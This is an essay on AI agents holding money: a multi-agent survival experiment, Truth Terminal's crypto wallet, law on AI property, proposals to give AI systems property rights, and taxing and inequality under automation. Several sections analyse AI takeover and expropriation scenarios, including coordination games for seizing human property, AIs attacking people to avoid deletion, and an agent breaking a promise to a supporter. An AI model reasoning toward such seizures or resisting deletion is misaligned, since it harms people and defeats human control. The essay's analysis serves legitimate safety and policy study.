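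In these cases, a principal bears the loss if the agent spends badly. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, instead gave agents balances on which their own survival depended. They ran 24 small worlds for up to 25 days, each with six agents that all used either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. An agent started with 38 units of "energy" and used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model. In most of the worlds, an agent dropped out when its energy reached zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day carried rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote and transfer energy, but their instructions suggested no strategy for doing so.

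An agent that did nothing would have run out of energy on day 13. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the average agent lasted about 11 days, because it spent roughly 20 units on model calls and earned only 13 from puzzles. The agents still made 86 transfers to one another, totalling about a seventh of their earnings. Thirty-four of these went to agents that could not otherwise have covered the next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang also found 20 loans, counting a transfer as a loan only if the agents had talked of a debt and energy was returned within a day.

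In a separate world without puzzles, the agents talked and chose how to provide public supplies, but transferred nothing to one another. Zhang and Shang infer that agents do not trade without productive work. One world is weak evidence for this, especially since the agents in two of the 12 worlds with puzzles also made no transfers.

In half of the worlds in the main experiment, an elected leader decided who could work on the puzzles. In the other half, the agents held the same elections, but software handed out the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality with Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one agent has everything. The average of the coefficients for work and energy was 0.085 higher when leaders controlled the work. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, but there were also fewer days when nobody got a puzzle, and agents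 spent less time shut out. With six worlds in each group, the result only just met their preregistered threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.025).

One candidate promised a supporter one of the three puzzles, won, and gave them to three other agents. It later admitted breaking the promise.

In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made only one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. But they still competed for puzzles, making 36 promises of access and exchanging five votes for it. A leader could gain this influence without owning the puzzles, because it decided who was allowed to earn. Zhang and Shang had even more power, since they wrote the rule that removed agents with an empty balance and could switch it off.

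### Truth Terminal's tokens

The best-known AI system with a fortune attached to it is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built on Meta's Llama model and that posts on the social network X. In October 2024, cryptocurrency traders created a token called GOAT in response to its posts. According to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the tokens allocated to the bot rose above a million dollars in value, so some people called it the first AI millionaire. By early 2025, strangers had donated more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper according to CryptoRank. Selling them would have raised much less, because selling large amounts of such a token can make its price collapse.

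Truth Terminal could not spend any of this by itself because, as Blockworks noted, it could not sign transactions. Ayrey, who could, wrote in a post relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* that he managed the bot's wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar entity, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. He also held 1.25 million GOAT that people had given him personally. At that stage, the bot's money was separate from his mainly because he said so and kept it in a different wallet.

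An earlier gift shows how much the bot depended on him. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen offered the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin and that it replied with a made-up address. Ayrey created a real wallet before Andreessen sent the money. The first purchase was $1,000 to Ayrey for access to an image generator. If this account is right, Truth Terminal may have requested the software, but its operator both controlled the wallet and sold the access.

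It is also unclear how much the bot itself did to earn the money. Ayrey posted that it wrote all its own tweets, but he told Agnew that he chooses among branches of its output and steers it toward novelty.

In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation to take over the wallet and the bot's intellectual property, after a review found that he was legally responsible for both. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that the foundation can hire staff and buy computer chips. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the foundation is a short-term solution, and the ultimate goal is for Truth Terminal to become autonomous. For now, the people who run the foundation manage the money, and the bot benefits only if they spend it on the bot.

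### Why an AI system cannot own its earnings

Only a legal person can own property. Human beings qualify, and so do companies and other organisations, because statutes allow them to own things, sue and be sued. American law gives software no such status. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to recognise an AI system as the author of a picture, partly because copyright first belongs to the author and a machine cannot own property.

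Software can nevertheless make deals that bind people. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The people or companies using the agents become the parties to the contract, so a system can buy and sell without owning anything.

A trust can come closer to giving an AI system property. The trustee owns the money but has to use it for a set purpose, such as keeping the system running. Trust law traditionally requires a beneficiary who can take a dishonest trustee to court. But Crawford (2026) points out in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the law now permits trusts for animals and, most likely, for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. She argues that the old requirement was really meant to ensure that somebody could monitor the trustee. An AI system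 cannot sue a trustee who misspends its upkeep money, so the trust would have to give some person that power.

Under a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern, a person would set up a limited liability company, sign an operating agreement that commits it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then leave. The company would own the money, the AI system would control how it was used, and no human member would have a claim to the profits. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so Bayern has also considered having two companies own each other. A court might refuse to recognise such an arrangement, and a legislature could forbid it.

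The US state of Idaho passed a law against legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by stopping AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and by assigning whatever they produce to the people or organisations responsible for them. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December 2026.

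Opinion abroad is divided too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called at Davos for a worldwide ban on AI personhood, according to the essay *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude’s constitution*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, invites AI to "free itself" in an article on the reading list for *The Personhood Predicament*, a law firm's podcast. Some proposals would change the law so that AI systems could own property. A ban on personhood would still allow ordinary delegation to AI agents. An agent like Claudius could run a shop in Idaho, because a company would own the shop.

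### Who can move the money and who can get it back

Legal ownership is a claim that courts will enforce. The owner can demand the money back, leave it to her children and use it to pay her debts, and she owes any tax on what it earns. Control of spending depends on who has the passwords and keys and who must approve payments.

How much control the owner keeps depends on whether she can stop the next payment and reverse the last one. If the translation program starts paying a fraudster on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, a limit of 50 dollars a day keeps the loss to about 200 dollars, while without a limit the program could empty the wallet. If only the program has the key, the company may have no way to stop it except by shutting down the computer it runs on. A court can order a bank to freeze an account and can jail a person who refuses to hand over a key, but it cannot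 put that kind of pressure on a program.

A person can approve every payment and still lose control of the spending. A human had to buy Claudius's stock, but Claudius found the suppliers and proposed the purchases. If the human had agreed to everything, Claudius would have controlled the spending almost as fully as if it had held the bank card. Korinek's agency rents, the gains that managers or machines take at their owners' expense, could arise in the same way. An owner can refuse a bad payment only if she has the time and knowledge to recognise it, and recognising one gets harder as agents make more payments and understand the business better than she does.

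## The proposal to let AI systems own property and pay taxes

Under current law, an AI system like Truth Terminal cannot own what it earns or what people give it. Several writers want to change that, mainly to protect people. AI systems able to do most paid work might also be able to take people's property, and these writers argue that systems with property of their own would have less reason to do so.

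In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues for giving AI systems property rights in a future where human work is worth nothing. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, he says that rights make little sense for a model like Claude Opus 4.5. He proposes them for later systems that keep the same goals from one situation to the next. These systems could refuse work, demand wages, sign contracts, and own land, shares and bonds. People could no longer own the systems, but they could still own land, data centres and companies, and would be rentiers, living on the income from their property.

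### From secure property to safe people

Assadi's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems that own things and trade with one another need a system of property that others respect.
2. If AI systems took everything people own, the remaining owners would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.
3. For most AI systems, that damage would cost more than their share of the takings.
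4. So AI systems would leave human owners alone, even if people produced nothing and could not defend themselves.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he estimates at roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war if Alaska resisted. Each American elsewhere would gain about 3,000 dollars. But the residents of every small state would then have to worry about being next, and he thinks this explains Alaska's safety better than affection for Alaskans does.

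He does not think property depends on a human instinct either. Many hunter-gatherer bands expected a good hunter to hand over his kill and sometimes murdered one who refused. If property is secure because large societies need it to be, AI systems might need secure property too, whatever their other goals.

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar case in 2009. In a passage that the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mostly wants her neighbours to obey the law. Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves as with people. If they had separate courts and land registers for their own affairs, they could ignore people's property titles without putting their own in doubt.

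### A coordination game

In a coordination game, each player does best by doing what the others do, and more than one common choice would work. For example, driving on the left or the right works as long as everyone uses the same side. A focal point is the choice that players expect one another to make without having discussed it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many picked Grand Central Terminal at noon.

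Assadi thinks existing property law would be a focal point that AI systems coordinate on. Suppose two AI systems own assets worth 10 each and people own assets worth 2. Each system can keep recognising all owners or switch to recognising only AI owners. If both switch, they split people's assets and each ends up with 11. If only one switches, they no longer agree on who owns what, trade between them breaks down, and each ends up with 2.

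| | The other recognises all owners | The other recognises only AI owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognise all owners** | 10 each | 2 each |
| **Recognise only AI owners** | 2 each | 11 each |

Both systems would gain if they switched together, but each should switch only if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that the other will. If each expects the other not to switch, people keep their property, even though neither system cares about people.

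An AI system has more reason to keep the old rule if it might be excluded next. Once AI owners have started excluding the useless, it could lose everything too, so it should discount the payoff of 11 from switching. If it puts that risk above about 9%, it prefers the old rule even when it is sure that the other system would switch too.

These results depend on people owning little. If people owned 20 instead of 2, switching together would give each system 20. Switching would then be worthwhile for a system even if the other were only 31% likely to switch, and the old rule would be better only if the risk of losing everything later exceeded one half. Assadi's mechanism therefore protects people less the more they own.

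### Whether working AI systems would fear being next

Filan's main objection is that AI systems could adopt a rule that takes property only from those who do no useful work. People would then lose all their property, and working AI systems would have no reason to fear losing theirs.

Assadi replies that AI systems will not stay useful for ever. If the weakest working systems save for years and a better generation then takes their jobs, they will become idle owners, as people did. They therefore have reason to oppose the rule from the start. The best systems might never expect to become obsolete, but they would still need the others. Assadi and Filan discuss a case in which the best systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay.

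But Filan points out that the best systems could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. The states that conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi answers that weaker systems could wreck their data centre before anyone took it. He also expects the economy to keep needing small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, in which case the victors would have to build new ones.

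His argument depends on AI systems caring about their savings after they stop working. People do, because they have decades left to live. An AI system that wanted only to finish its tasks would lose nothing if its savings were taken in retirement, and one whose goals and bank account passed to an improved successor might never retire at all. Assadi suggests that if upgrades can keep AI systems employable, they might also keep people employable. Filan thinks upgrading people is unlikely to be as easy, because the human brain wasn't designed to be upgraded, as an AI system can be.

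The eating habits of people who work on AI risk are a rough test of this kind of caution. These people take seriously that minds far more capable than ours may soon decide how to treat us, which gives them a reason to set a good example by treating weaker animals well. Filan believes that they are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most are not. Assadi says the comparison is unfair because pigs do not observe any rule against killing that people could break, and because AI systems will know from the start that better ones are coming. I don't expect these eating habits to settle how AI systems will behave, but they do show that a person can see the argument and still not act on it.

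### When the protection would fail

Assadi names three arrangements that could replace universal property. In one, a single system outgrows everyone else and keeps everything. It would have no trading partners to scare off and no one able to threaten it.

Assadi gives a 5–10% chance to runaway improvement that could produce such a system. His estimate starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. He thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1. He then lowers the odds because past progress also used growing supplies of chips and data, which could not keep pace with a sudden burst. The range is his own judgment, based on estimates he calls extremely noisy.

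In another arrangement, only AI systems with superhuman skill at coordinating have property. If they could all agree to switch and trust one another to do it, they would move straight to the 11s in the table. Assadi says even very clever systems might fail to agree, because they may hide how strong they are and cannot easily bind their future selves. Sharing their code would not fully reassure anyone, because a neural network is opaque even to itself. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one side might leave a back door in it.

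All of this shows only that coordination will be imperfect, and his argument needs more than that. In the game, a system switches once it thinks the other is about 47% likely to switch. A credible public announcement by a few large systems might be enough to create that expectation.

The last arrangement gives property only to AI systems, simply because they are AI. This would be a natural focal point, since everyone can tell which group they belong to. Assadi replies that most such divisions never lead to war, and he sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite against people when mixed alliances are possible. He thinks that denying AI systems rights would make the division more obvious, and he compares the result to slave revolts such as Haiti's, after which the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. Equal property rights would remove that grievance, but they would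 also create a large class of human owners living on rent from AI workers, which could become another grievance.

Assadi told AXRP that he puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 5–10% if governments follow his advice and perhaps twice that if they do not.

### War Communism, the Cherokees and Tasmania

Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and abolished private trade. Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The policy cannot explain all of these losses, because Russia was also in a civil war, straight after a world war.

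A larger problem is that the Bolsheviks took property from people who were growing the food and running the factories, whereas AI systems would be taking it from people who did neither. Japan after the Second World War is a closer match. Under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The tenants kept working the land, other owners kept their property, and the economy grew rapidly for the next two decades. An occupying army backed the reform, which may have made it easier to believe that the government would not go on to take other property. Still, the reform shows that a state can dispossess rentiers without ruining confidence in property generally.

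The history of the Cherokees challenges Assadi's argument more than he acknowledges. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and set up a government modelled on that of the United States. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and forced them west to what is now Oklahoma.

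Assadi thinks this was irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned that the United States would not keep its word and fought harder. That may be true, but the Cherokees' treaties, farms and favourable Supreme Court ruling from 1832 did not save them. White Americans also did not start to doubt their own titles. For generations, their property was secure under laws that gave people of other races much weaker protection or none. A rule that applied only to AI systems would likewise leave human property secure.

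Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation was rational. British colonists arrived in the early 19th century, killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants and exiled most of the survivors. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system, and the lack of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate. It is doubtful that nobody could negotiate, because the governor's agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded most of the remaining bands to give themselves up in the early 1830s. The colonists could make agreements with the Tasmanians but had little need to keep them.

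Filan asked whether the gap between AI systems and people would eventually become as wide. Assadi accepts that it would, but expects that by then both will have lived under the same property law for a long time. The Cherokees also shared treaties and courts with the United States, though for decades rather than centuries.

He also gives examples of conquerors who did not take everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. In each case the conquerors wanted either help in governing or taxes from people who worked, and a population that lived off its investments without working could offer neither.

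### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make a case that depends on people continuing to have something to offer. They start from today's law, which lets a company delete or retrain any AI system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system would therefore have nothing to lose by resisting, and people who expected it to resist would have more reason to act first.

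In the proposal's example, which is a prisoner's dilemma, people and AI systems each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this problem. People would lose about as much from such a right as the AI system would gain, so the system would expect them to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. A treaty against attacking would not work either, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained 5,001,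 more than it could have won by attacking.

They leave out discounting, the lower value that people put on later gains, and say that including it would generally require more trades. That is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Peace would survive if both sides discounted the future by nearly 20% a year with one trade a day, but by no more than 0.06% with one trade a year. The trades must therefore be frequent, or much larger than 3.

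They must also continue after machines can do everything better. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less able can be worthwhile because it frees your own time. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which is short of computer chips. It could use a robot to maintain its servers, but controlling the robot would take chip time away from the search. Hiring a person would use no chips, so the system hires one and pays her with something it can spare.

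If the system is short of energy instead, the argument fails, because keeping a person alive uses energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Korinek's model includes the same rivalry over irreproducible resources. In Cai and colleagues' work, powerful agents never buy from weaker ones, which is another reason to doubt that such trade would last.

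If it did last, people would be safer than under Assadi's argument alone, because anyone who robbed them would lose a useful partner as well as a good reputation. Salib and Goldstein also offer some evidence from history, though all of it involves partners who had work to sell. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today, and about twice as many studies link trade between countries with peace as with conflict.

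Property would also make AI systems easier to punish, because they would have savings and contracts to lose. A court cannot fine a system that owns nothing, and threatening to delete it adds little if its owner was going to delete it anyway. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AI systems some rights that people have, including privacy and the freedom to copy or improve themselves, since a sudden increase in their power could make attacking worthwhile again.

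### Taxing the machines' earnings

Secure property rights protect people who already own something, but in the earlier economy of 100 people, 95 owned no AI systems. Under Assadi's argument, they would stay as poor as before. Dwarkesh Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* therefore also proposes taxing AI systems to pay for a UBI. Patel compares these systems to workers who fund the pensions of strangers. The systems would pay because paying would be easier than leaving or becoming outlaws, as long as the tax rate stayed well below something like 99%.

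Governments already tax people and companies that cannot vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments set the rates so high that owning property becomes pointless. A country that taxed foreign companies that heavily would lose their business.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood ask what governments could tax as AI systems take over first the work and then the spending. In the earlier example of an economy of 100 units, a 20% tax on wages raises 12 units when wages total 60, but only 2 when wages fall to 10.

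As long as people own the machines, a government can replace the lost revenue by taxing what people buy. If the five owners and everyone else spend the full 100 units on themselves, a 20% tax on that spending raises 20 units. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect consumption taxes to become more important once AI displaces human work.

This stops working when machines absorb most of the output. If AI systems spend their 90 units on more machines, people have only their 10 units of wages to spend, and the tax raises 2 units, all from people. A tax on human consumption can move money between people, but it cannot bring them any of the AI systems' 90 units.

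The government would then have to tax the AI systems directly, which Korinek and Lockwood treat as a harvesting problem. If a fishing fleet takes too many fish this year, fewer remain to breed. Taxing a growing AI economy similarly leaves less for future growth, because the AI systems cannot invest what they pay in tax.

Suppose AI systems own assets of 100, earn 20% a year on them and reinvest what is left after tax. A 50% tax brings in 10 the first year, and the assets grow by 10% a year. A 25% tax brings in only 5 the first year, but the assets grow by 15% a year. After 16 years the lower tax raises more each year, and by the 23rd payment it has raised more in total. Someone who is 80 or has no other income would still want the higher rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future.

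The lower tax also leaves the machines with far more property, which matters if property brings power. After 23 years their assets would be nearly 2,500 under the 25% tax and about 900 under the 50% tax.

A tax on AI profits would need a definition of profit, too. Companies can deduct the cost of electricity and, under many tax codes, some or all of the cost of new equipment. If an AI system could deduct every chip it bought, it would owe nothing when it spent its whole income on chips. People cannot deduct food, though Korinek classes both food and chips as absorption. A government could avoid the problem by taxing AI systems' assets, or their use of land, energy and computing power.

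### Moving away and taking a little at a time

Patel worries that taxes will push growth to what he calls an "AI Somalia", a place with little tax and no monitoring. Suppose an AI company can earn 100 in the United States, where it is near factories, power stations and suppliers, and 70 in an untaxed desert. The United States can take up to 30 in tax before the company would keep more by leaving. If the desert gets its own power stations and the company can earn 90 there, the limit falls to 10.

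For now, people own nearly all the chips, factories and power stations, and Patel expects AI systems that rent them to outgrow any that leave and start from nothing. People could lose this advantage and find it hard to recover. He points out that sub-Saharan Africa was richer per person than China in 1960, before China built clusters of firms and skills that African countries would now struggle to copy.

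Taxes on land and energy are harder to escape than taxes on profit, because a company that moves abroad cannot take a river or a building plot with it. A tax on sales to local customers would also still apply after a company moved, but it would raise little if most of its customers were machines that had moved too.

People could also lose their property gradually. Assadi argues mainly against taking everything, but the fear that protects Alaska would be much weaker if the other states took only 2% of its wealth a year. AI systems might raise fees, force sales at low prices or tax rents until human owners had little left, and they could do this legally if they also wrote the law.

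Assadi accepts that this can be rational. He thinks Jefferson's policy was rational, even though it might have left a tribe with a tenth of its land. The tribe could still have been better off, he says, because modern farming needs much less land. In his view, people who have fought AI systems or denied them all rights may end up with less than they were owed, but still with something. Such a settlement could ruin someone who lives on rent from one flat.

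Filan raises another way the protection could weaken. Once one AI system has taken some human property, the others may have less reason to hold back. If each of 100 systems independently had a 0.5% chance of taking some, the chance that at least one would do so is 39%. Assadi concedes that this is somewhat concerning, but hopes AI systems would police one another to protect property rights, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land.

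### Whether AI property would shrink the human share

Assadi expects AI systems to end up controlling most property regardless of the law, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. This prediction confuses control with ownership. Under present law, the money that an AI system earns and invests belongs to its principal, whoever controls it in practice. Letting AI systems own property would end the principal's claim to that money.

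How much people would lose would depend on what AI systems could charge for their work. If anyone could copy the systems freely, competition among the copies would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Most of the income would then go to the owners of chips, land and power stations, and the AI systems would be what Korinek called emancipated but broke. If the law restricted copying, as Salib and Goldstein want for safety, each system could charge more and save more.

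Companies might also stop building systems that could keep their own wages. Filan has suggested that, for this reason, rights for AI are a disguised proposal to pause its development. Assadi answers that companies could train their systems to hand over their wages willingly, which would reward the companies for getting the training right. Assadi also suggests that the law could give the maker a share in each system's earnings, or that the system could pay a tax.

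Filan doubts that property rights would add much to the training, since a company that can train a system to hand over its wages can presumably also train it to leave people's property alone. Assadi agrees that rights would add little if companies could be sure of doing this forever, but he expects the values of later generations of AI systems to drift, and he wants the property system in place before they do.

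Even if AI systems started with a small share of all assets, they could eventually own as much as people. Suppose people own 90% of all assets and AI systems 10%, and every asset returns 5% a year. People spend three fifths of their return, so their wealth grows by 2% a year. AI systems reinvest all of their return, so their wealth grows by 5%. AI systems would catch up with people after about 76 years, or sooner if they also saved from their wages. To keep the shares at 90% and 10%, a government would have to take 3% of the AI systems' assets every year, which is three fifths of their return, and give it to people to spend. A tax that heavy would also give AI systems a strong reason to move somewhere that did not charge it.

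## People living on the profits of machines they own

If AI systems never own property, people could live on income from what they owned while machines did the work. How well each person lived would depend on what they owned when wages stopped mattering and how fast it grew afterwards.

In December 2025 Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, asked how such an economy would affect inequality among people. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes break it up. He summarizes the danger as r > g. When the return on capital, r, exceeds the economy's growth rate, g, a fortune grows faster than wages if its owner reinvests most of the return. Trammell and Patel think Piketty's argument will probably hold in the future, although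 they think he was wrong about the past.

### Hammers and hands

As long as production needs people, building more machines tends to raise wages, as in Korinek and Suh's model. A third hammer is of little use to a carpenter, so its owner earns little from it. Employers with idle tools compete for carpenters and bid up their pay.

The table compares two economies, each with 100 workers. In one, machines are useless without workers, and output is 2KL/(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. In the other, a machine can do anything a worker can, and output is (K + L)/2. In both, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and each machine earns what one more machine would add.

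| Machines | Wage if machines need workers | Capital share | Wage if machines replace workers | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 300 | 1.13 | 25% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 900 | 1.62 | 10% | 0.50 | 90% |

If machines need workers, tripling the number of machines more than doubles the wage. The owners earn 37.5 instead of 50, despite having three times as much equipment, so saving by the rich benefits workers. If machines replace workers, adding machines leaves wages unchanged and the owners receive all the added output. The capital share then approaches 100% as the number of machines grows, even though no worker's pay falls.

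Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift towards machines when workers become relatively more expensive. Adding capital raises the capital share if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. In the table, the elasticity is one half in the first economy and infinite in the second.

Piketty believed that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one replaces the other, had long been above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour. If robots could already replace workers and outnumbered them ten to one, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much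 as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on improving the robots. Economic growth would probably have been accelerating too if capital could easily replace labour, because machines could have multiplied without more people to run them.

Piketty's main evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when capital was scarce but its share of income fell instead of rising. The economist Matthew Rognlie found that this pattern disappears after correcting for depreciation and prices and excluding housing, which provides shelter with hardly any labour. In rich countries the capital share has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be a strange coincidence if machines had been replacing workers throughout.

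Full automation would end this pattern even if it did not reach every job. Trammell and Patel's argument requires only that each human service have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers do not shift their spending heavily towards the human version. Imas's relational sector is the main challenge to that assumption. Trammell responds in a later essay for Forethought, citing Joachim Hubmer's research on the United States. Richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, and machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both could have raised labour's share of income, but it still fell because firms kept finding new uses for capital.

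### What people own at the start

Once nearly all income comes from capital, a person's share of income is roughly her share of capital. Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, the 0-to-1 scale that Zhang and Shang applied to their agents. If a population has two groups and everyone within a group has the same income, the Gini is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. In the earlier economy of 100 people, the five untaxed owners of AI systems get 90.5% of income, so the Gini is 0.855. If a public fund owns half the systems, the Gini drops to about 0.43.

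About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages fell to nothing and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would therefore rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

But people own very different mixes of assets, and the assets likely to gain most from automation are the most concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, these figures would imply a Gini coefficient of 0.90. Ownership is also unequal within each group, so the true figure must be higher. In 2022, 42% of Americans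 owned no shares. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated than ownership of public shares.

About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. A suburban house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity, so its owner has no claim on the growth in those industries, and a trillionaire would not want to buy it. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house, 411,000 dollars, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's price therefore pays for a building that wears out or a location near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect neither to gain much from automation.

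Owning a house protects a person from rising rents if demand from machines raises the price of land. But living in it doesn't provide money for food, so if she loses her wages she may have to sell it to someone who still has an income.

### Saving rate times return

Wealth grows at its owner's saving rate times her return, so heavy savers' wealth would grow faster than other people's, as it did for the AI systems that reinvested everything in the earlier example. At a return of 10%, wealth grows by 5% a year for people who reinvest half their returns and by 10% for people who reinvest everything. At the start of the table, people who reinvest half own 90% of the wealth.

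| Year | Wealth of those who reinvest half | Wealth of those who reinvest everything | Share of those who reinvest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 389 | 174 | 69% |
| 60 | 1,681 | 3,045 | 36% |

The two groups are level after about 47 years. If the growth rates were 5% and 6% instead, this would take about 230 years, so the timing depends heavily on the size of the gap. But if any gap lasts, the faster-growing group will eventually have almost everything.

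In an economy that needs workers, heavy saving lowers returns and raises wages, which limits how much savers gain. Trammell and Patel think this limit would disappear under full automation. If everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and nobody suffered a shock, they think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. If the rich instead saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns, it would keep rising.

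Larger investors can earn higher returns because finding and checking investments has a fixed cost. Paying $100,000 to examine a company uses up 10% of a million-dollar investment but only 0.01% of a billion-dollar one. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. The best opportunities are also increasingly closed to small savers. Privately held firms had 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and have 19% now, partly because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making such companies easier to assess or by pooling small savings cheaply, but Trammell and Patel think it is unlikely to close the gap completely.

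Today founders with little capital sometimes overtake inherited fortunes. If AI systems started the companies instead, the founder's reward would go to whoever owned the systems, and people with little capital could no longer get rich this way. A family that spent its fortune could not earn another, because its children would have no wages to save from. Poor countries would also lose the advantage of low wages, which has helped many of them grow quickly by bringing in foreign equipment for their workers to use. Oil or minerals would help some of these countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

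Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Suppose a coin toss adds 50% to a stake or takes away 40%. The average gain is 5%, yet someone who stakes everything each time loses 10% after one win and one loss, since 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. Someone who stakes a quarter of her wealth each time gains just over 1% over the same two tosses. An investor following the Kelly rule stakes the share of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which here is a quarter. Trammell and Patel argue that if people save equally and face the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

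### A tax on capital in every country

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, could keep wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal. They accept that the tax would slow growth, the drawback Korinek and Lockwood describe in their harvesting problem. But governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as an incentive to work hard.

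Economists often prefer taxing what people spend. A critique of Piketty on VoxEU argued that a consumption tax reduces what wealth can buy just as effectively, and that governments could count political donations as consumption to limit the influence of the rich. Trammell and Patel grant that in a simple automated economy, a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not distort anyone's choices. But it would not stop ownership from concentrating, because the largest fortunes belong to people who reinvest, and a tax on spending lets them keep their machines.

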